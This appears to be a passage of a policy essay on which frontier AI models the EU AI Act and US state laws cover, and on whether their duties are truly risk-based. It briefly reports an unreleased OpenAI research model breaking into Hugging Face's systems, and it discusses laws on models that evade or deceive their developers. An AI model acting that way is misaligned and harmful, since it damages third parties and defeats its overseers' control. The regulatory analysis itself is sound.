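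The incident involved two of the specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence, but no customer had misused a product. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš argues that the Act may cover a model its developer has never released, and that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

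There are good arguments for and against coverage. The main one against is that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as a company that places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service, and a company that only experiments with a model has done neither.

On the other side, Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and a provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, which is often long before release. Recital 97 also implies that the Act covers some internal uses, because it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

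The Code addresses risks from unreleased models. It requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to stop development if they find the risks unacceptable. It also counts a company's own use of a model as "use" and treats AI models as a possible insider threat to the company's security. But the Code cannot extend the Act. Its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a model that Article 3(63) excludes is also outside the Code.

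The answer therefore depends on what kind of unreleased model is involved.

| Model | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| A test version of a model already on sale in the EU | Yes; the Code includes versions without safeguards |
| An unreleased model from the same training run as one on sale | Probably, since the Commission treats later versions as the same model |
| A separate model that staff use to build the company's products | Disputed; it depends on whether that use is "essential" |
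| A separate model used only in experiments | Probably not, unless it affects people's rights |

If Sol was on sale in the EU, it belongs in the first row. Where the research model belongs depends on which training run it came from and what OpenAI's staff used it for. Even if the model was purely experimental, the break-in may have taken it outside the exemption in Recital 97, because breaking into another company's systems can affect the people whose data is stored there. But that would be an awkward rule, because the developer would take on its duties only after the harm they are meant to prevent.

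A clear exclusion for internal models would be worse. Developers increasingly use AI to build and test new AI, as Andrš notes, so their most capable models may do a lot of work before release. The danger of outsiders using a model for cyber offence begins mostly when the model is released or stolen, but loss of control can become a danger as soon as a company gives a model tools and a task. A duty that started at release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

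## Whether the duties depart from risk-based regulation

Under Recital 26 of the AI Act, rules for AI systems should follow a "clearly defined risk-based approach" and fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" the systems create. Critics argue that the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk depart from this approach. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) makes the most detailed case, concluding that such rules have "nothing in common" with risk-based regulation as Ebers describes it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), written a month after the political agreement, considers the same criticism and calls its validity "elusive". The two papers disagree partly because regulators and lawyers use "risk-based" in several senses.

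### What "risk-based" can mean

Palumbo, citing the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, notes that EU digital laws use risk to define duties, set the scope of the law and target enforcement. A law can do one of these without the others.

In the simplest form of risk-based regulation, a legislature sorts activities into tiers and imposes stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. Driving licences work this way. A lorry driver needs more training than a car driver, although nobody estimates how likely each applicant is to crash. The AI Act uses the same method to sort AI systems into four tiers.

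In a more demanding sense, a law is risk-based only if its duties match the probability and severity of harm in the particular case. A lorry driver with a clean record might then have lighter duties than a car driver who has had three accidents. Ebers applies a standard of this kind to the Act. He expects a risk-based law to weigh risks against benefits, treat technologies neutrally, classify risks on evidence, keep burdens proportionate and correct its classifications when they prove wrong. He accepts that regulators can have other aims, such as eliminating risk altogether, but argues that the Act aims to balance safety against the cost of regulation.

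"Risk-based" can also describe how an authority uses its staff. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes regulators who start from "risks not rules" because they cannot enforce every rule against every firm. Such a regulator decides which harms to prevent and how much risk to tolerate, then scores each firm and sends inspectors to those with the worst scores. Suppose a food authority oversees 1,000 restaurants but can make only 200 visits a year. If it mostly visits restaurants with poor records, its enforcement is risk-based, even though every restaurant has the same hygiene duties.

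Hazard-based rules are easy to confuse with risk-based rules, but they are based on the harm a thing could cause, however people use it. For example, the EU generally refuses to approve a pesticide ingredient that it classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless exposure is negligible. A purely risk-based rule would allow the ingredient if farmers could use it in a way that kept the number of cancers acceptably low.

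The precautionary principle lets authorities act before scientists have established how large a risk is. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, although nobody had proved that the resistance it encouraged in animals would pass to people. The court added that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

### Ebers's argument

The case against the model duties has four premises:

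1. Duties can be risk-based only if the provider can foresee how people will use the product.
2. A general-purpose model has no set use, so its provider cannot foresee this.
3. Systemic risk concerns the impact on the market or society, not the probability of a particular harm.
4. The threshold that puts models in the systemic-risk class came from a political compromise, not from evidence.

Ebers concludes from these premises that the duties in Article 55 are not risk-based. A longer version of the article, the Stanford–Vienna working paper *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes the point about use most strongly, calling it "impossible" for providers to foresee, assess and mitigate the concrete risks of models with so many uses.

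Ebers disclosed support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association that says it commissioned the report and calls the report independent. The funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make any premise false. Ebers considers it reasonable to require model developers to give downstream companies documentation, and he thinks the Commission can fix most of the faults he finds without a new law.

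His complaint in September 2024 that providers had no guidance on what counts as a systemic risk is one of several he made, and it is now out of date. The Code of Practice, published ten months later, named four systemic risks.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) places the model rules outside the original approach because they were not in the Commission's draft. Their late addition explains why their chapter fits awkwardly with the rest of the law, but the rules could still be risk-based.

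### Foreseeing harm without knowing the use

A manufacturer may know what harm its product can do without knowing who will buy it. A company that makes ammonium nitrate fertiliser cannot predict what each customer will grow, but it knows that people can make bombs from the fertiliser. The EU therefore restricts the public's access to concentrated ammonium nitrate.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) applies similar reasoning to models, arguing that legal duties should depend partly on who can foresee and control a danger. The developer of a language model can foresee that people might use it to spread disinformation, write malware or learn how to make chemical weapons, and the developer controls the training data, design and built-in safeguards. The company that puts the model in a product controls other things, such as who may use the product and whether a person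 checks its answers. Teichmann therefore wants both to have duties.

Capability evaluations make this reply practical. A developer can run them before any customer builds a product on the model, although they measure only part of the risk.

The reply is weaker for harms that depend on context. Ebers gives the example of Google's Gemini, which produced ethnically diverse but historically inaccurate pictures, including black Vikings and female popes. The same diversity would be welcome in a picture of an office. A developer can test for some general patterns of bias, but it cannot use those tests to determine whether every later product will treat people fairly.

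Ebers's premise about use therefore holds for much of the risk of discrimination but not for cyber offence or help with weapons. It would be a strong objection to a law that made model developers responsible for every harm in every product, but it is weaker against Article 55 as the Code applies it, because three of the Code's four specified risks mainly concern what a model can do or whether people can control it.

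### One fix for many products

Leaving the whole burden with downstream companies also has drawbacks. Suppose 200 companies build products on one model, and each pays €50,000 for a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, for a total of €10 million. If each has a 99% chance of building a sound filter, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A criminal needs to find only one weak product. For €2 million, the model's developer might instead train the model to refuse such requests, which would protect all 200 products.

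*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes the dispute that led the legislature to regulate both models and systems. System makers said they could not answer for risks that came from someone else's model. Model developers replied that the risks became real only when someone built a system. Both arguments had merit, but a law that accepted both would have left nobody responsible. Kutterer identifies a further weakness in the Council's position of December 2022, which covered general-purpose AI only where it might be used for high-risk purposes. A developer could have escaped the duties by forbidding those purposes in its terms of use.

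A fix in the model can also block legitimate uses. If the developer trains the model to refuse all questions about breaking into networks, a security firm can no longer use it to test a client's defences. The developer can reduce this problem by giving fuller access to customers it has vetted, but it may not know enough about the other products built on the model to weigh risk against usefulness for each one.

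Some expert evidence suggests that model-level measures can work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports a survey of 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The researchers collected possible measures from the literature and refined the list with 15 people at a June 2024 workshop. They asked the specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four systemic risks if developers of large general-purpose models adopted it. The specialists could also mark a measure as technically infeasible and choose their preferred combination of up to ten measures.

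Eight measures stood out. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of specialists who agreed that each would work, across the four risks.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
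| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar governance | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the specialists surveyed considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The two measures with the highest minimum agreement, incident reporting and risk assessment, closely match duties in Article 55. A developer can adopt both without knowing what products its customers make, so the survey is evidence against the claim that a developer can do nothing useful until it knows how its model will be used.

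This evidence is limited to specialists' opinions about the measures and doesn't include records of harm that the measures prevented. The researchers chose the specialists for their standing in the field, not at random, and only six of them (7.9%) came from industry. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The specialists rated the measures on the assumption that the law would require them, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. Most importantly for Ebers's argument, they rated effectiveness, not whether the benefits justified the burdens, so a measure they considered effective could still be disproportionate.

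### Whether systemic risk leaves out probability

Ebers's claim that systemic risk does not concern probability is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a kind of "risk", a term that includes probability throughout the Act. The reference to an impact on the Union market or on society narrows the harms that count, but does not remove the need to ask how likely they are. Article 56(2)(d) also requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their "severity and probability".

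He is right that the law can put a model in the class without anyone estimating a probability. Classification depends on capabilities or impact, and the provider estimates the probability later, in its assessment. He is also right that this estimate will usually be less precise than an insurer's estimate of car accidents.

Ebers distinguishes risks, which people can quantify, from uncertainties, which they cannot. If "risk-based" applied only to quantifiable risks, it would exclude much of what regulators already do under that name. Black and Baldwin note that some regulators have many past incidents to learn from, while others face rare events or dangers whose probability cannot be calculated. Regulators' assessments may be "highly quantitative", as in environmental regulation, or mostly qualitative, as in British food safety. Black and Baldwin also warn that a numerical score can hide the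 doubts of the official who gave it. A provider that calls a risk "moderate" because it lacks good figures is therefore following ordinary practice in risk-based supervision, although outsiders will find its judgement harder to check.

### A known risk and an uncertain one

Suppose a warehouse robot has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that injures 100 people. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100, or one injury a year. Suppose also that a general-purpose model might help somebody carry out an attack that injures a million people. Experts can say only that the yearly chance of such an attack is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected harm is then between 1 and 1,000 injuries a year.

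The robot's risk is much better understood, but the model's expected harm is at least as large at every point in the range. A regulator that acted only on well-measured probabilities would regulate the robot and ignore the model. The Act's definition of risk does not imply this approach, because it does not require anyone to know the probability precisely.

The regulator still can't turn the range into a single number without a further assumption. If every probability in the range is equally plausible, the average expected harm is about 500 injuries a year. If each tenfold interval within the range is equally plausible, it is about 145. Both assumptions are defensible, so experts who agree on the range could disagree about how much the developer should spend on safety.

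The range is also why a duty to assess may be better than an immediate ban or no rule. Suppose the model's true probability is either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³, each equally likely, and that society values avoiding one injury at €100,000. Safeguards cost €20 million a year and prevent 90% of the harm. A test that reveals the true probability costs €1 million.

| Policy | Cost if the chance is 10⁻⁶ (€m) | Cost if the chance is 10⁻³ (€m) | Average (€m) |
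|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| Always add safeguards | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Test, then add safeguards only if needed | 1.1 | 31 | 16 |

Testing first has the lowest average cost because it avoids unnecessary safeguards in one case and most of the harm in the other. In practice, a capability evaluation cannot reveal the probability of an attack so exactly. If the test were worthless and the developer added safeguards anyway, the average cost would rise to €26 million, slightly more than adding them without a test. The case for Article 55 therefore depends heavily on how informative evaluations are. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) treats this as a distinct regulatory challenge, because the EU wants to manage risk effectively without compromising innovation and technical progress.

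A critic could object that anyone can invent a disaster with a million victims and attach a tiny probability to it. If the lower end of the range were one in a billion, the model's expected harm could be as little as 0.001 injuries a year, far below the robot's. A large number of potential victims does not remove the need for evidence that the danger is real. The ruling on virginiamycin similarly required precaution to have a scientific basis. The evidence is stronger for cyber offence than for some other systemic risks, because models have already completed simulated attacks.

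Precaution is also easier to justify when the law imposes lighter duties, and Article 55 does not ban a model merely because a disaster is conceivable. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as trying to reconcile the precautionary principle with proportionality. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche go further, saying the Act largely avoids a precautionary approach to innovation because it sets principles and lets developers work out the details with the authorities. That description fits what Article 55 requires better than it fits the point at which the duties begin, since they apply before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

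Calling the duties precautionary would not make them unlawful. Ebers relies on the principle of proportionality and quotes the Court of Justice's test from the 1990 *Fedesa* case. There, the Court upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock even though national authorities disagreed about the danger. It said it would overturn such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". *Fedesa* concerned agricultural policy, but the Court also gives the legislature wide discretion over the internal market. A court could therefore agree with Ebers that the duties are not strictly risk-based and still uphold them.

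### Carey's yes-or-no objection

Carey objects that the rules class a model as either having systemic risk or not, whereas they sort AI systems into several tiers. He argues that this yes-or-no classification replaces proportionality, the central principle of risk-based governance, with a "blanket approach".

The contrast between the rules for models and those for systems is less sharp than that. The chapter on models also has three levels of duties, counting the lighter ones for some open-source models. Each boundary between the tiers for systems is also a yes-or-no test, since a recruitment tool, for example, is either high-risk or not. Regulators who sort firms by risk vary widely in how many categories they use. According to Black and Baldwin, some use three, while the UK's Financial Services Authority used fifteen.

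The duties also vary within the systemic-risk class. Under the Code, the required safeguards depend on the risk tier the model has reached, and some models that are no more dangerous than ones already on the market need less outside evaluation.

Carey's objection still applies to the fixed part of the burden, such as the framework, evaluations and reports that the Code requires. Suppose these cost €3 million a year before the provider adds any safeguards. That amount is trivial if the model's expected harm is €1 billion, but excessive if it is €100,000. A provider just outside the class pays none of it, even if its model is nearly as dangerous. Adding more levels would reduce this jump in cost, but would give developers and officials more boundaries to argue about.

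Hacker and colleagues defend the single boundary better. They argue that a legislature may, for practical reasons, legitimately limit Article 55 to some of the models that pose systemic risk, without implying that the others are safe. On this view, the class is like the food authority's list of restaurants to visit, and directs limited attention to the models that probably deserve it most. The Act's definition weakens this defence because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and so presents a choice about whom to supervise as a fact about where the risk lies.

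### The objection from technological neutrality

Technological neutrality is a long-standing principle of EU law on telecommunications, data protection and cybersecurity. Ebers counts it as a feature of risk-based regulation and objects that the model rules govern a technology instead of the risk of its application. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche distinguish three versions of the principle, and the compute threshold has a different problem under each.

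One version of technology neutrality forbids discrimination between technologies that serve the same function. The compute threshold can violate it when distillation keeps a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP. A second version concerns whether the law will last as technology changes, and the fixed figure for training compute is already outdated. A third holds that the state should not steer innovation, but a developer close to the threshold may choose a training method because it uses less compute, even if another method would produce a safer model.

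Meyers and colleagues cite the EU's 2002 rules for communications services as an example of what can go wrong. The rules applied to traditional telephone calls but not to many internet calls, although both let people talk to each other. Telephone companies complained for years that competitors such as Skype had lighter duties, until the EU widened its definition of communications services.

However, Meyers and colleagues accept that a law may depart from neutrality by using a technical criterion if it is a reasonable proxy for risk. They also mention other possible justifications, such as making a rule easier to administer or harder to evade. They doubt whether training compute will remain a good enough proxy, which is a question of evidence rather than principle.

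Ebers himself argues that the Act should not have imposed the same high-risk requirements on predictable, rule-following software as on machine learning, because the two pose different risks. He therefore accepts distinctions between technologies when the technology predicts the danger. His objection to the compute threshold must be that compute predicts danger badly, not that the law should never consider how a model was made.

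The objection also applies to less of the law than it first appears to. Meyers and colleagues consider the definition of a general-purpose model largely neutral because it refers mainly to what the model can do. "High-impact capabilities" is neutral for the same reason. Article 55 does not require developers to build a particular kind of model or train it in a particular way. The Commission could replace the compute threshold with a better test and leave the Article 55 duties unchanged. Ebers recommends a similar approach, in which the Commission would use real-world evidence and new benchmarks to decide which models belong in the class.

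### The high-risk list under the same standard

The obvious baseline for judging whether the duties depart from risk-based regulation is the high-risk list for systems, but Ebers argues that this list is not truly risk-based either.

Ebers points out that neither the Act nor the documents published with it explain how the legislature chose the areas in Annex III. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council later added areas and prohibitions with little or no justification. Ebers calls the result a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". He describes the threshold for models in similar terms.

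The list also classifies typical uses in advance instead of assessing each product. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector where it is used, and its provider must then document why an exception applies. A health app that gives advice on exercise and nutrition may fall outside the high-risk rules because it is not a medical device, although bad advice could injure its users.

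Ebers's complaint about benefits also applies to both sets of rules. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. An opaque program that detects illness more accurately than a transparent one might pass that test. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, but only as one factor among many. Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designating models, does not mention benefits. A model that finds software flaws for both attackers and defenders could therefore be designated without anyone weighing its value to the defenders.

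The rules for systems and the rules for models differ in how a provider can leave the stricter class. The provider of a system on the Annex III list can decide for itself that the system does not belong in that class, while the provider of a model above the compute threshold must persuade the Commission. Evidence about an individual product can therefore change its classification more easily under the rules for systems.

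### The meaning on which the charge succeeds

The table applies each meaning of "risk-based" to both sets of rules. The last row adds a narrower meaning that Ebers often assumes, under which duties must follow from a product's intended use.

| Meaning of "risk-based" | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous tiers have stricter duties | Yes | Yes, though the tiers are coarse |
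| Duties match the assessed probability and severity in each case | Only partly, because a list decides most cases | Only partly, because capabilities decide who has to make the assessment |
| Enforcement concentrates on the worst risks | Depends on national authorities | Yes, if the AI Office chooses its cases well |
| Duties follow from the intended use | Yes | No |

The duties on general-purpose models depart from risk-based regulation if every duty must rest on an individual assessment of probability and severity. But the Act's high-risk list also fails that test, as Ebers accepts, so the test cannot show that the model rules departed from a sounder method elsewhere in the Act. The model rules depart from the rest of the Act only if "risk-based" means "based on use". The Commission's 2021 proposal was risk-based in that sense, but a legislature can also respond to risk by regulating what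 a product is capable of doing, as EU law on chemicals and explosives does.

Palumbo reaches a compatible conclusion, treating the management of systemic risk as a distinctive form of risk-based regulation, not a break with it. He finds it unprecedented that companies must assess risks to values such as public security and civic discourse, which are politically contested and which the law leaves largely undefined. That is a serious objection to some of the duties, but a law that regulated only specific uses could have the same problem.

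Ebers himself doubts that a risk-based approach suits every harm. He argues that rights set minimum standards that people cannot simply trade against efficiency, and that an average across society can hide a severe injustice to one person. If a model falsely accused somebody of murder, the expected harm per user could be low even though the harm to that person was severe. Departing from risk-based regulation to protect such a right would not in itself make a rule worse.

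Ebers's criticism is stronger against some of the basic duties in Article 53. Kutterer notes that these duties apply to providers whatever risk their models pose. The duty to have a copyright policy, for instance, protects authors and publishers, and Ebers argues that it has no connection with the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act is meant to address.

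## Other ways to draw the boundary

A law on general-purpose models can define the danger, or choose which companies to regulate, differently from the AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that frontier AI rules in different places use similar methods, such as risk assessment and public safety plans, but differ on what to govern. Three American states define the danger in terms of deaths and monetary damage. Other proposals would select companies by their spending, or define the risk first and decide separately who has duties.

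### Catastrophic risk in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its duties concern "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

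- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to some invented cases.

| Foreseeable harm | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
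|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | More than 50 deaths and a listed cause |
| The same attack kills or seriously injures 40 people | No | Too few victims |
| A model attacks a power company on its own and destroys equipment worth $2 billion | Yes | Damage above $1 billion and no human oversight |
| Criminals direct the model through every step of that attack | Probably not | People supervised the model |
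| A model ranks women below equally qualified men in a million job applications | No | No injury, property damage or listed cause |
| Years of false answers weaken public trust in the courts | No | No single incident and no listed cause |

Most of these answers need little legal argument, which is the main advantage of a numerical definition. Nobody has to decide what "specific to" means or whether an injury to dignity affects a market. But the definition leaves out discrimination and the slow erosion of institutions, however many people they affect. It also seems to leave out cyberattacks directed by people, which the EU's Code of Practice includes. Small harms that add up may not count either. If a model stole $11,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $1.1 billion, but each theft might be a separate incident, and the statute does not define "incident".

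The statute gives numbers only for how severe the harm must be. A developer that estimates a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack cannot tell from the statute whether that risk is "material". Lawyers can also argue about what counts as "expert-level" help or "meaningful" oversight.

An exception in California's SB 53 avoids a problem in the AI Act. Under the level reading of the Act, a frontier model's risk may stop being systemic once older models are almost as dangerous. SB 53 disregards risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". It therefore ignores instructions found in a library book but still counts instructions that people can otherwise get only from older language models, so older models never become part of the baseline.

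### Who has duties under the state laws

SB 53 uses separate thresholds to decide which companies have duties. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The developer must have used that much compute itself, so a company that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model is apparently not covered.

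The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. How the AI Act treats internal use is disputed.

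Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Late amendments to the bill introduced this lighter report on each model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A startup with $40 million in revenue can raise several hundred million dollars from investors and spend it on a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have only these lighter duties, no matter how dangerous the model was.

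New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same two thresholds. So does Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The laws differ mainly in how they check on developers.

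| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Main addition to California's rules | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs | A yearly independent audit |

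Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits, which begin in 2028, the most significant difference. Their effect will reach well beyond Illinois because, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, each of the three laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in its state.

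According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are trained on the answers of larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The change gave developers a nearly uniform test in the two states but removed a rule that could have covered capable small models.

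Leaving discrimination out of the RAISE Act was a choice about which law should deal with it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The drafters of the EU's Code gave a similar reason for leaving fundamental rights off their list, and CDT's reply to them also applies here. A narrow definition does little harm if other laws cover the cases it leaves out, but someone has to check that they do.

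The high threshold for harm also limits which incidents developers must report to the authorities. SB 53, which was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in might still have to be reported under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is injured.

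SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's thresholds. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. It openly chose to leave such models out of SB 53 for now, and the AI Act's definition leaves them out too.

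These laws mostly require disclosure, so mistakes about whom to cover also do less harm than they would under Article 55. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

### Regulating the company

The state laws still begin with a model and its training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes beginning with the company instead. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper says that a law could count spending on compute alone. A covered company's duties would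 extend to all its risky activities at the frontier, including those that involve no particular model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because the safety of a model depends on how its developer monitors, protects and updates it. A failure elsewhere in a bank can make its products risky overnight, so American regulators supervise much of finance company by company. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

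Some dangers are hard to assign to a single model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a hostile government build powerful models. Or a developer might have one model that is very good at acting independently but lacks information about pathogens, and a weaker one that has it. Each could pass its own tests, but together they could help with an attack. A duty to assess the company's activities as a whole would cover both cases. Article 55 requires providers to protect their models and physical infrastructure, but it does not mention training methods.

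Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission needs rules about training runs and the one-third threshold to decide this. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a company could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. It would also report major decisions made between those reports, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

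They also object that using dangerous capabilities as the legal trigger gives developers a reason not to test for them, because a developer would acquire duties by finding that its model can help make a weapon. A spending threshold removes that incentive, since it applies whatever the tests show.

Spending is also easier for legislators to understand than training compute, but it can be difficult to count. A company that buys $1.2 billion of chips may record the cost over four years, at $300 million a year, and the sample wording does not specify which figure counts. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. SB 53 deals with the same problem by adding affiliates'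 revenue to the developer's own.

Company size can also be a poor guide to who is building frontier models. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that thresholds based on the company may catch large firms that are only exploring AI. For example, a supermarket chain has huge revenue but may train only a few small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counting only spending on AI development, which avoids most of this problem. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) still prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. It also argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so the law should make it quick and easy to update.

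### A dangerous model from a small company

The more serious objection is that a company can spend little and still release a dangerous model. Developers need less and less compute to reach a given ability, so a model that costs $1 billion to develop today may soon be affordable for companies far below the spending threshold. The protein model ESM3 would probably fall outside the law already. The sample wording covers only the development of models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a model limited to proteins would not be covered however much its developer spent.

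Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue it would still be necessary, because frontier companies would still create risks that others did not, and society would need to learn about those risks first. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing in defences for critical infrastructure.

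This reply justifies supervising the largest companies, but it doesn't justify limiting supervision to them. A law can also combine the two kinds of trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention laws that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and then regulate the developer's activities as a whole. SB 53 comes close to that design, since its frameworks must cover internal governance and security as well as model testing. A law could also cover any company that meets either a compute or a spending threshold, which would include some small developers with very large training runs.

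### Separating the risk from the models covered

Hacker and colleagues start by asking what makes a harm systemic, which neither a damage threshold nor a spending threshold explains. They derive four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and research on complex systems, and apply them to harms including false statements by language models.

| Criterion | What to ask | Example: false statements by models |
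|---|---|---|
| Scale and scope | Does the harm affect a large part of a system? | Millions of people receive false answers |
| Collective harm | Is the damage greater than the sum of individual losses? | People stop trusting evidence, including true evidence |
| Irreversibility | Could the damage be lasting? | Correcting each error does not restore the lost trust |
| Complexity | Can the harm spread in ways that are hard to predict or contain? | Other products repeat the errors |

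By these criteria, widespread falsehoods can be systemic even if the model that produces them is not among the most advanced.

The framework also distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can appear:

- **A single model:** hundreds of products depend on one model, so they all inherit its faults.
- **Several models:** models with similar training data or designs fail in the same way at the same time.
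- **A model and a platform:** a social network spreads a model's harmful output, as X did with sexualised images from Grok.
- **A model and an institution:** a police force uses a model that learned from biased records, sends more patrols to the same districts and so entrenches the bias.

Risk at the level of several models is closest to systemic risk in finance. Suppose four banks use trading models that each make a disastrous mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, all four models make one on the same day about once in 100 million days. If the mistakes come from a shared flaw, all four make one together about once in 100 days. Article 55 is badly suited to this risk because it places duties on each model's provider, and no provider can test its rivals' models for a shared flaw before release. A regulator that received test results from every provider would be more likely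 to find one.

Hacker and colleagues also count environmental damage as a systemic risk, because data centres consume energy and water on a large scale and carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries. They argue that this damage qualifies even under the present Act, since advanced models use disproportionately more energy, especially when they reason at length. That argument is weaker than their case for changing the definition, because total consumption depends on use as well as size. A small model that needs one unit of energy per answer and gives 100 million answers uses ten times as much energy as a large model that needs ten units per answer and gives one million.

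Their main proposal is to separate two questions that Article 3(65) combines: what systemic risk is, and which providers must deal with it. The definition would cover negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale along the value chain. It would no longer refer to the most advanced models or to the Union market. The legislature would have to change the wording, but in the meantime guidelines or a new recital could clarify that an impact on the Union market need not be purely economic.

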